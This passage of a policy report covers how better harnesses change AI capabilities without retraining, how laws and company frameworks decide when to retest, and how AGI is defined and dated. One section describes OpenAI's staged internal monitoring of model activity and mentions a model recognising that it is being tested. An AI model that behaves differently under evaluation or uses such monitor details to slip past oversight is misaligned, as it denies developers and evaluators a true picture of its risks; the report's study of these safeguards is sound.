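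Stelling and colleagues point out that a better harness can make new safeguards necessary even if the model has not changed. They also find that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" let companies put off decisions about important steps. The scores date from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, and they measure companies' written policies, which may differ from their practices.

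Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was again rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the revision will combine safeguards for training and deployment.

### What the laws count

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. They treat a model as beginning with its large initial training run, and they count any later development by the same provider, before or after release, as part of the same model. A provider therefore can't escape its duties by training a model a little more and renaming it, but it also doesn't automatically need a new set of documents when it trains the model further.

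A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Hardly any of the enhancements described in this report come close. The fine-tuning techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey typically use less than 1% of the original training compute, which is less than a thirtieth of the threshold. A harness uses no training compute, so under this test, building one doesn't make a company the provider of the model, however good the harness is.

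When the provider makes the change, the EU Code of Practice is more relevant. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company applies the code. OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The framework gives three examples of such grounds: further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

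The harness case could count as an integration that increases risk, so this rule can apply even if the model hasn't been retrained. OpenAI still has to notice the increase, and to help it do so, it may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed.

OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It doesn't consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable one within a month. The last exception saves work, because the new model will have its own report. But customers may keep using the old model, with its improved harness, long after the new one is released.

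California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model that uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations in initial training and 0.2 × 10²⁶ in reinforcement learning is therefore covered. As in Europe, adding a harness does not increase the total.

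If a model is already over the threshold, its developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially", but it requires large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide what qualifies. So whether the harness case needs a new report in California depends largely on the developer's own definition. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the definition loose.

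New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows the Californian model, so the result in the harness case should be much the same.

Compute thresholds are still useful for deciding which companies a law should cover, because a regulator can apply them before anyone has tested a model. They are much less useful for deciding when to test a model again. A law could instead require a new assessment whenever a configuration beats the last fully tested one by a stated amount on a stated set of tasks. The change in the harness case would then trigger a test, no matter who made it or how little it cost. But the tasks would go out of date quickly, and a developer might avoid running them.

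### Monitoring between tests

Continuous monitoring doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right date. OpenAI's internal system, as OpenAI described it in August 2026, works in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token.
2. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
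3. The system aims to send an alert within 30 minutes.
4. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.

Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and large reinforcement learning runs, and did not cover every run that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, it extended this requirement to all other tool use. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much inference compute as the activity it covers.

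This system looks for bad behaviour, so it won't reveal that a model has become better at something harmless, or that it could do something dangerous if anyone asked. To learn when a retest is due, a developer could monitor whether customers regularly use the model to complete tasks it failed before release. In the harness case, a rise in finished research projects might show up in the logs within days. Privacy rules and the difficulty of judging success from a log would limit this monitoring, and it wouldn't work for downloaded weights, which run on other people's machines.

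### Evaluators inside the companies

When a developer monitors its own system, it still judges its own results. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators lasting access inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against relying on tests of the final checkpoint shortly before public release, which are often the only tests outsiders have done. Some of the worst risks can arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. Apollo argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and a model may recognise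 that it is being tested. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team has six people, who have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material.

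Reuters describes three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. In the lowest, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

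OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz worries that the accord's weaker standard has replaced Altman's pledge.

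Access like METR's could help a lot in the harness case. Staff with access to internal systems might see a new harness and its test scores before launch, and could report publicly that nobody had repeated the safety tests. But they have no access to customer data or the model's architecture, so they can examine Anthropic's own harnesses much more easily than those its customers build.

### Cost, access and independence

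Repeated testing has to be funded. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that evaluators need "a viable business model". Most evaluators are small non-profits, and new models arrive faster than ever. An evaluator with six staff can't repeat a full set of tests after every update to every Anthropic product.

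Paying evaluators directly creates another problem. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will fund the work of Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they have other significant business with. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding.

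The companies also choose their evaluators and can limit what those evaluators learn. Reuters reported earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. Evaluators who rely on conversations with staff will also learn less if the staff are afraid to talk. CNBC reports that OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

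These objections are reasons to use outside evaluators selectively. A developer can run inexpensive automated tests on every update and publish its rule for when an update needs a full test. Outside evaluators can then check whether the developer followed the rule, which takes far less work than testing every update themselves.

### When someone else makes the improvement

The better harness may instead come from an outside company, or from two people at a university, as Moghe and Chin's harness for DeepSeek V3.2 did. The model's developer may then know nothing about it. Its builders know what they changed, but they may lack the expertise to test whether the system can help someone make biological weapons, or access to a version of the model without refusals.

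The rules on modified models leave most of the responsibility unassigned. The EU's one-third test counts only training compute. OpenAI's examples under the Code of Practice refer to integrations into its own systems. OpenAI's 2025 framework does commit the company to follow new elicitation techniques, which would include harnesses that other people have published, and to reassess its evaluations "as needed", but it sets no deadline.

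A developer can't test every harness that people build, but because *B*(*t*) is a maximum, it mainly needs to test the strongest set-up that people are known to be using for each kind of risk. It could find candidates in published results, and it might find others in its own logs. The developer is also in the best position to act on the result, because it can add filters or withdraw access through the API.

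The builder of a harness could reasonably have the smaller duty of telling the model's developer about a large gain on a dangerous task and waiting a short time before releasing the harness. Security researchers similarly report software flaws before publishing them. This duty would do little about people who want to misuse the model, since they would not report anything.

A developer can't recall a model after releasing its weights, but evaluators can still retest it and warn governments and defenders about what people can now do with it.

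## What a claim that a system is general refers to

People may later use a downloaded model to do things that no tester managed at its release, even though its weights have not changed. Someone who called the model narrow then may have been wrong about the weights but right about every system built on them at the time. Claims about AGI can also be about either the weights or the systems built on them, and the main definitions resolve this ambiguity in different ways.

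### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework called Levels of AGI. It rates how well a system performs compared with people and, separately, how general it is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, list what the higher levels require across most tasks:

| Level | Performance required |
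|---|---|
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human |

Narrow systems also have levels. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". General systems from around 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent.

The framework rates systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues consider the potential to do people's work enough, even if a system isn't in use, because legal, ethical or safety concerns may keep a capable system from being deployed. The tasks do have to resemble real work.

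A level therefore describes something closer to *B*, the best performance anyone has shown, than to *S*, the performance customers get. It can rise when someone builds a better harness, but a new filter can't lower it. How much it rises depends on whether "potential" means what a system can do with today's harnesses or with any harness that someone might one day build. The same weights could get a different level under each reading. A level could also fall without any change to the system if skilled adults got better at the tasks.

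Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework classifies systems as either "narrow" or "general". They propose five grades of generality instead, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence built from a century of statistical work on ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 is AGI. Their scores for two OpenAI models were:

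| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zero scores for memory storage depend on whether testers allow outside help. In a typical test, the AI reads a short story or a phone number and has to recall it in a new session, after 48 hours' worth of other experience. Testers must switch off external tools such as internet search. They must do the same when testing whether a model makes up facts, because the aim is to measure what the model itself can recall.

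A long context window can stand in for long-term memory, and a search tool can stand in for accurate recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", and both can make a system look more general than it is. Long contexts take a lot of computation and can't hold weeks of accumulated work, while search retrieves facts from a database without building up experience. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

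Their definition thus applies to a system without some of its supports. A better search tool wouldn't change a system's score, but a memory module added after release could raise GPT-5's from 57 to as much as 67, even if it improved nothing else. Notes that a harness saves between sessions are harder to classify, because they could count as part of the AI's memory or as an external tool. A system with a well-kept notes file might pass the phone number test if the notes count as memory, but score zero if they count as a tool.

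Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage would still earn nine points towards AGI from speed alone. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend publishing the whole profile, because a system with a total of 90 could still be unable to store any memories. But the weights affect only totals below 100. The definition requires a total of 100 for AGI, which takes full marks on every ability regardless of the weights.

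### Learning a skill and earning money

ARC Prize defines an AGI as a system that can learn any skill that people can, as efficiently as they do. A system that could do every existing job wouldn't meet this definition if it needed ten times as much practice as a person to learn a new one. Prior knowledge isn't required, so a system that knew very little would qualify if it learned as broadly and efficiently as people do. No finite set of games can establish that a system can learn every skill that people can, although failure to learn a game would be evidence that it can't.

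The verdict also depends on the unit used to measure efficiency. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set its human baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished each level. GPT-6 Astra, run at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Measured in actions, it learns more efficiently than people do.

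Astra is less efficient than people when efficiency is measured in money. ARC Prize paid human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, roughly 27 times the testers' basic fee. A large enough price cut would make Astra as efficient as people in dollars too, without changing how it learns.

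OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition applies to a whole system, including its tools, so almost any later improvement can change whether it qualifies. The standard can also change. If AI makes a kind of work almost free, that work may stop being a large part of what the economy values, and a system would then have to do well at whatever replaces it.

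OpenAI and Microsoft have also reportedly used a financial test, under which an AI counts as AGI if it can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject such tests because a narrow technology can earn a lot of money, as the iPhone has. A change in price or competition could also make a system pass or fail the test without any change in what it can do.

### What it means for a model to have a capability

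Definitions based on potential depend on what it means for a model to be able to do something. AI researchers usually assume that a model has an ability if it succeeds reliably in some set-up. Two philosophers argue that this isn't enough, because a model can succeed by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer "57" to any question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer without doing the addition. Similarly, a model that has memorised a test's answers can get hundreds of questions right without working them out.

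Their alternative, the conditional analysis of model abilities, adapts an old idea about people, that they can do whatever they would do if they tried. On this account, a model has an ability if there is a set-up in which its output is reliably correct when it tries to do the task. The philosophers say a model is "trying" when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, without assuming that the model has intentions.

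A tester can check for it by changing the input. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, and writing "plus" instead of a plus sign should not. The model that was told to answer "57" fails the first check. The full procedure is:

1. Write many questions that call for the ability.
2. Put them to the model in several different set-ups.
3. Discard the outputs that don't count as attempts, using a check chosen in advance.
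4. See whether the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions in at least one set-up.

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 chemistry questions and answers 54 of the other 60 correctly. A customer sees a success rate of 54%, while an analysis that counts only the questions the model answered gives 90%.

This account distinguishes between changes that look alike from outside. Adding a few solved examples to a prompt can get a model to attempt the right task, and asking it to reason step by step makes success more likely once it does. Neither gives the model a new ability, because the account already covers every possible prompt. Refusal training mostly makes the model attempt something less often, so the ability usually remains. If the training worked so well that no prompt could produce an attempt, it would be natural to say the ability was gone, and the philosophers accept that their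 account may need an amendment for that case.

A model keeps its general ability behind an outside filter, even a perfect one that stops it from exercising that ability in that product. Similarly, a person can still break vases even if the one in front of them is wrapped in thick padding.

Fine-tuning produces a different model on this account too, but if a skill appears after very little fine-tuning, the original model probably already had it.

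Harnesses are harder to classify. The philosophers identify a model with its weights and architecture, and treat everything else as test conditions. They regard this division as a convention, though, and suggest that anything every test keeps fixed can reasonably count as part of the model. By this rule, software behind a company's API would be part of the model for outside testers, who can't vary it, but not for the company's own engineers, who can. A harness that links many model calls in complicated ways may even amount to a new model.

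On this account, a comparison of models should give each one the set-up in which it does best, even if the set-ups differ, because the same conditions can limit some models more than others. By this reasoning, ARC Prize's Provider Adapter is better than its Standard harness for comparing abilities.

How reliably a system must succeed to count as having a capability remains an open question. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's capability if the chance of success on each attempt exceeds a small cut-off, typically between 0.1% and 1%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* requires reliable success within a finite compute budget. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts meets the first standard but may well miss the second. That success rate may be more than enough to worry about if the ability is dangerous, but it is too low for work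 such as accounting.

The conditional analysis is weakest at the step that discards non-attempts, because someone defending a model can dismiss almost any failure as a case where it wasn't really trying. It helps to choose in advance how to check whether the model was trying. But testers can't always tell from a model's behaviour which task it was performing, and the philosophers expect that they will sometimes have to examine its internal workings.

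### Positive and negative claims

Let *A* be the set of admissible configurations, each a combination *a* of a harness, a compute budget and a stored state. Let *P*ₜ(*w*, *a*) be the score of weights *w* in configuration *a* on tasks of kind *t*, and let θₜ be the level required on those tasks. Then "these weights are general" means:

There is an *a* in *A* such that, for every kind of task *t*, *P*ₜ(*w*, *a*) ≥ θₜ.

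"These weights are not general" means that every configuration in *A* falls short on at least one kind of task.

One configuration that genuinely succeeds at a task is enough to prove that a system can do it. The claim that the system can't do the task covers every admissible configuration, including those nobody has built, so failures can make it more likely but can't prove it. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, looked unable to solve most of a set of puzzles until Moghe and Chin built a better harness for it.

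A claim that a system is general covers every kind of task in the chosen range. If a system passes all of 300 randomly chosen tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for such tasks is still about 1%. It may also be unable to do the next kind of task that somebody thinks of. The claim is therefore provisional, since a new task could overturn it, just as a new harness could overturn a claim that a system is not general.

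Under the definition, a single configuration must work for every task. If each task could have its own configuration, a developer could build a separate harness for every test and call the result general. The developer could even package the harnesses with a program that recognises each test and picks the right one. To prevent this, testers have to fix the configuration before they choose the tasks.

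Negative claims become much easier to test when *A* is small. For example, testers can check, at least roughly, whether any harness published before a certain date gets a model above 50% for under $100 a task. Claims about a product are even easier to test, because they concern only what the developer is serving. Testers can find out whether the public version of Astra refuses to write exploits by asking it to write one.

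Some limits look permanent only because people assume a particular *A*. The version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues assessed scored zero on auditory processing because it could not take in sound. A harness could send recordings to a separate speech recognition model and give GPT-4 the transcript. Whether that counts as GPT-4 following speech depends on whether an admissible harness may contain another model.

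### What a harness may contain

Without limits on *A*, every model counts as general. Anyone could connect a very weak model to a harness that throws away the model's output and passes each request to a team of human experts. The combined system would pass most tests, but none of its success would come from the model. A harness could also contain an answer key or a stronger model.

Possible limits include a cap on cost, a requirement that one harness work across many fields, and a rule about who supplied the knowledge. The table shows how some harnesses fare under each:

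| What the harness adds | Affordable? | Works across fields? | Is the model the source of the solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key for a known test | yes | no | no |
| Human experts on call | usually not | yes | no |
| Stronger general model | often | yes | no |
| Endless guesses with an automatic checker | no | wherever answers are checkable | yes |
| Programs the model wrote for familiar puzzles | yes | no | yes |
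| Automatic summaries of a long job | yes | yes | yes |

No single column excludes every doubtful case. A stronger model can meet the cost cap and work in every field, so only the rule about knowledge excludes it. Endless guessing uses no outside knowledge, so only the cost cap excludes it. A library of programs that a model wrote for puzzles it has already seen can meet the cost cap and be entirely the model's own work, but it doesn't help with anything new.

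The knowledge rule is the hardest to apply. Everything a language model has learned came from people or their records, so evaluators can't require that the knowledge start with the model, but they can check whether somebody supplied a solution to this particular kind of task. A search engine is a borderline case, because the model might use it to look up a general fact or to find the finished answer. Levels of AGI ignores how a system gets its results, while Hendrycks and colleagues switch search off when testing some abilities, so part of their disagreement is about which system configurations to allow.

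Testers can measure where a solution came from by changing one part at a time. If they replace the model with a much weaker one and the score stays the same, most of the solution came from the harness. They can also change the help the model receives, an approach similar to the conditional analysis. If they put a mistake in the experts' advice and the model repeats it every time, copying is the best explanation of its output.

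A model can supply its own solution, as Astra did in the PRO-LONG harness, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around. It then added programs to handle combat and predict the patrols' movements, and another to check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize still treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. The human baseline also depends on the tools people have, so a comparison with people who have laptops might come out differently.

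### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

At the launch of Astra on 3 September, OpenAI president Greg Brockman suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time. He added that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. This was a prediction of how people will later describe a period, and it included no definition, test or configuration.

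OpenAI's evidence was strong results in many fields, including 98% on a test of expert mathematics and 95.9% on reconstructing three-dimensional objects in design software. The same evidence included lower scores of 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers system administration and programming, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step business tasks. These lower scores matter much more to someone who sets a minimum for each field than to someone who judges generality by an average. These percentages don't measure how people would do on the same tests.

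ARC Prize, which had given Astra its most famous score, declined to call the system AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said that even a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the world outside them is more complicated and open-ended. ARC Prize does believe, however, that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

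Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called Astra impressive. He wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that the central unknown is how robustly it can build symbolic models of a situation. He suspected that it would do best where answers are easy to verify and would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He complained that enthusiasts had received early access and sceptics had not. He proposed trying Astra on ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on in late 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them.

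Marcus's 2022 definition of AGI, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), already required "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, so he has endorsed a standard that a model without long-term memory can't meet, however well it plays games.

His question about robustness concerns the model, and more testing can help answer it. Live Science reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found Astra level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an overall index. Astra ranked below Sol on workplace tasks from 44 occupations and did worse in customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. These results are a good reason to doubt that Astra is better than Sol in every area. They are weaker evidence that Astra's weights can't do the work, because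 the same weights might perform better with a different harness.

The argument about the two ARC scores concerns the system. Constantin (2026) is right that the weights were the same in both runs, but the title, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role, because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored far lower with the same kind of memory settings.

A related complaint is that the reported scores changed. A draft that OpenAI sent to news organisations before the launch gave the ARC score as 98.6%, but the published page gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's results contain both figures, for maximum and high effort in the same harness, so OpenAI may have switched settings. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, blamed the change on "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests with slightly different prompts, harnesses or budgets to find the highest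 score.

Whether this practice is misleading depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know what the weights can do should search for the best configuration, as safety testers do, but the best score is a poor guide to what a customer will get. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many configurations it tried and what each one scored.

Brockman and ARC Prize define AGI differently, so running the games again could not settle their disagreement. Their claims may both be true. Historians could later date the arrival of AGI to September 2026 because of what followed, even if Astra met none of the definitions above.

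### A configuration, a budget and a date

One way to avoid these confusions is to state the configuration, budget and date with every claim. "Astra has mastered ARC-AGI-3" would become "On 3 September 2026, Astra scored 99.9% on the 55 semi-private games, in one run at high effort in the Provider Adapter harness, for $18,817." Everyone in the dispute can accept that sentence, and it stays true even if Astra is later updated.

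Labels of this kind also help with negative claims. "Astra can't do this task" becomes a statement about which set-ups testers tried, how often and at what cost. A reader can then see whether the tests covered a new harness.

Even with accurate labels, a developer can publish results for only the five flattering configurations out of fifty. And customers often can't see which checkpoint or filter they are using, so they can't say which configuration their experience applies to.

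A deeper objection is that people want to know whether AGI exists, and a list of scores labelled by configuration sets no single threshold for deciding. The same objection applies to schemes with several levels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that Levels of AGI gives a structured space in which to place systems, but no single point at which AGI begins. Using several levels makes it harder to change the standard after a system meets it. But there is no formal procedure for revising the levels or the benchmarks, and revisions remain tied to Google DeepMind, a company that builds the systems being rated.

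A threshold is still possible, and the labels show what it would have to specify. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a yes-or-no test for each level of ability. Testers group their tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and fix the resources a system may use. To pass, the system's worst result in every family must clear a minimum, so strong mathematics can't make up for poor memory. The testers also limit how far the score may drop when they alter the tests slightly.

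The proposal also shows how much a threshold depends on its author's choices. Its AGI level requires sustained, autonomous self-improvement across many kinds of tests. A system that outperformed people at everything but never improved itself would not qualify, even though it might easily meet OpenAI's economic definition.

Thresholds based on human performance are also hard to apply. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the Levels of AGI framework, argues that existing efforts don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Before anyone can say that a system is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, somebody has to test skilled adults on those tasks, with a stated time limit and set of tools.

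The objection is therefore partly right. Labelling can settle most arguments about systems and some about models, but it doesn't determine which definition to use. A security agency worried about hacking needs to know what a model can do in the best set-up an attacker could afford. An employer cares whether the product it can buy today does the employer's work reliably, and a scientist studying intelligence may care more about how fast a system learns. These people would define "general" differently even if they agreed about every test result.

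A single threshold is still useful to people who have agreed on it for a particular purpose, especially if money or legal duties depend on whether a system meets it. They need to set the allowed configurations, the budget and the date before they see the scores, and to name a judge who doesn't gain from either verdict.

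## When AGI would be said to have arrived

People who agree on a threshold, the allowed configurations and a budget can still disagree about the day a system crossed the threshold. A developer finishes training a model on one date and releases it on another, and somebody else may build the harness that gets it over the threshold a year later. Forecasters who give a date for AGI have to choose which of these events counts as its arrival. OpenAI and Microsoft had the same problem, because for years money and legal rights under their contract depended on when AGI arrived.

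### One system, several dates

Suppose everyone accepts a ten-part test of AGI that allows any general-purpose harness. An invented model then has this history:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 March 2028 | The developer finishes training the weights and never changes them again |
| 2 June 2028 | The developer releases the model in its own harness, where it fails two of the ten parts |
| 14 February 2029 | An outside team builds a harness in which the same weights pass all ten |
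| 20 March 2029 | The team publishes its results |
| 9 July 2029 | An independent laboratory repeats the test and confirms them |
| 1 October 2029 | A price cut brings the cost below five times that of human labour |
| 15 January 2030 | Most members of an expert panel agree that AGI exists |

The first and last dates are 22 months apart, and the weights didn't change in that time. If AGI is a property of weights, it arrived on 12 March 2028, although nobody could have known until the following February. Dating AGI to the release would place its arrival on a day when the product failed the test. If AGI means a complete working system, it arrived on 14 February 2029, when *B*(*t*), the best score anyone had obtained, reached the threshold. *S*(*t*), the performance customers get, may not have reached the threshold even by 2030, because the developer doesn't have to adopt the outside team's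 harness.

Some forecasting questions don't settle which of these dates counts. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, dated AGI to when somebody develops a system capable of passing a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. *AGI When?*, a question on the prediction market site Manifold, uses the year in which such a system exists. Under either wording, the invented model could count from 2028 or from 2029, depending on whether weights that lack only a better harness are already "capable".

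### What Metaculus counts

The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about AGI, one on the first "weakly general" AI system and one on the first "general" system. The requirements below come from an older version of the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and from a copy of the stronger one, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*:

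| | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | reliably pass a fairly easy Turing test | pass a two-hour test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to unmask it |
| Knowledge and language | 90% on puzzles about ambiguous sentences | at least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average |
| Maths or programming | 75th percentile on the SAT maths section, from images of the pages | 90% on interview-level programming problems |
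| Action | explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assemble a detailed model car from instructions |

Both questions require a "single unified software system" that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question. It can't be a set of separate parts that each specialise in one of the tests, so a program that recognises each test and passes it to a dedicated harness wouldn't qualify. A general harness such as Codex would probably be acceptable, but neither text mentions harnesses, web search or saved notes. The stronger question does let testers attach robot hardware.

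Neither text mentions fine-tuning after release. The weaker question limits what training may include, allowing fewer than ten SAT exams but any number of clearly different maths problems. A developer could therefore fine-tune a released model and enter the new version. It is less clear whether a developer could use one checkpoint to pass the conversation test and a later one, under the same name, to pass the programming test. A single system has to meet all the criteria, but they don't define when two checkpoints are the same system.

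The stronger question also limits repeated sampling. On the programming problems, a system can't produce fifty programs and be scored on the best. A harness that writes fifty, tests them itself and submits one would probably be allowed. Neither question has a price limit.

For both questions, the arrival date is the day a public report first describes the system and its capabilities, provided that someone later judges the system to qualify. In the invented history, this is 20 March 2029, even though confirmation came in July. A "confident credible statement" from the developer that a system meets the criteria can also settle either question. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Greg Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide about Astra. Such a belief wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't address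 the criteria.

Under this rule, AGI can turn out to have arrived in the past. On 26 October 2026, the lower quartile of Metaculus forecasts for the weakly general system was 23 September 2026, so forecasters were putting about a quarter of the probability on dates that had already passed. Some may expect judges to decide that an existing system qualified when its developer announced it. Others may not have updated an old prediction.

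### Waiting for experts to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which this would happen. The AGI has to be a commercially available system that:

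- outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, judged by how people performed in 2025
- costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour

In the invented history, AGI would be said to have arrived in January 2030. Without the price cut, the panel should have said that it had not arrived, even though the system had been passing the test for months. A model that only its developer's staff can use doesn't count either, however capable it is.

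A footnote to the same post defines the event as the first year in which a commercial system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition sets a higher standard of performance, but it has no price limit and allows some exceptions. The post doesn't reconcile the two wordings.

Predicting when a panel will agree that AGI has arrived is also different from predicting when it will arrive. A panellist may think that a system will qualify in 2035 but that most colleagues won't accept it until 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report because of an error involving a question framed this way. The panel is also a three-year project, so it won't exist in 2050 unless someone extends it.

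The research group AI Impacts used a different definition in its 2023 survey of AI researchers. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. This definition includes physical work and excludes machines that cost more to run than a human worker. A machine could meet it without being released or generally accepted as AGI.

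### How much the definitions explain

The latest medians are far apart:

| Forecast | Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | October 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, general | October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Expert panel, majority agrees | April–May 2026 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |
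| Superforecasters, same question | April–May 2026 | 2047 | not given |

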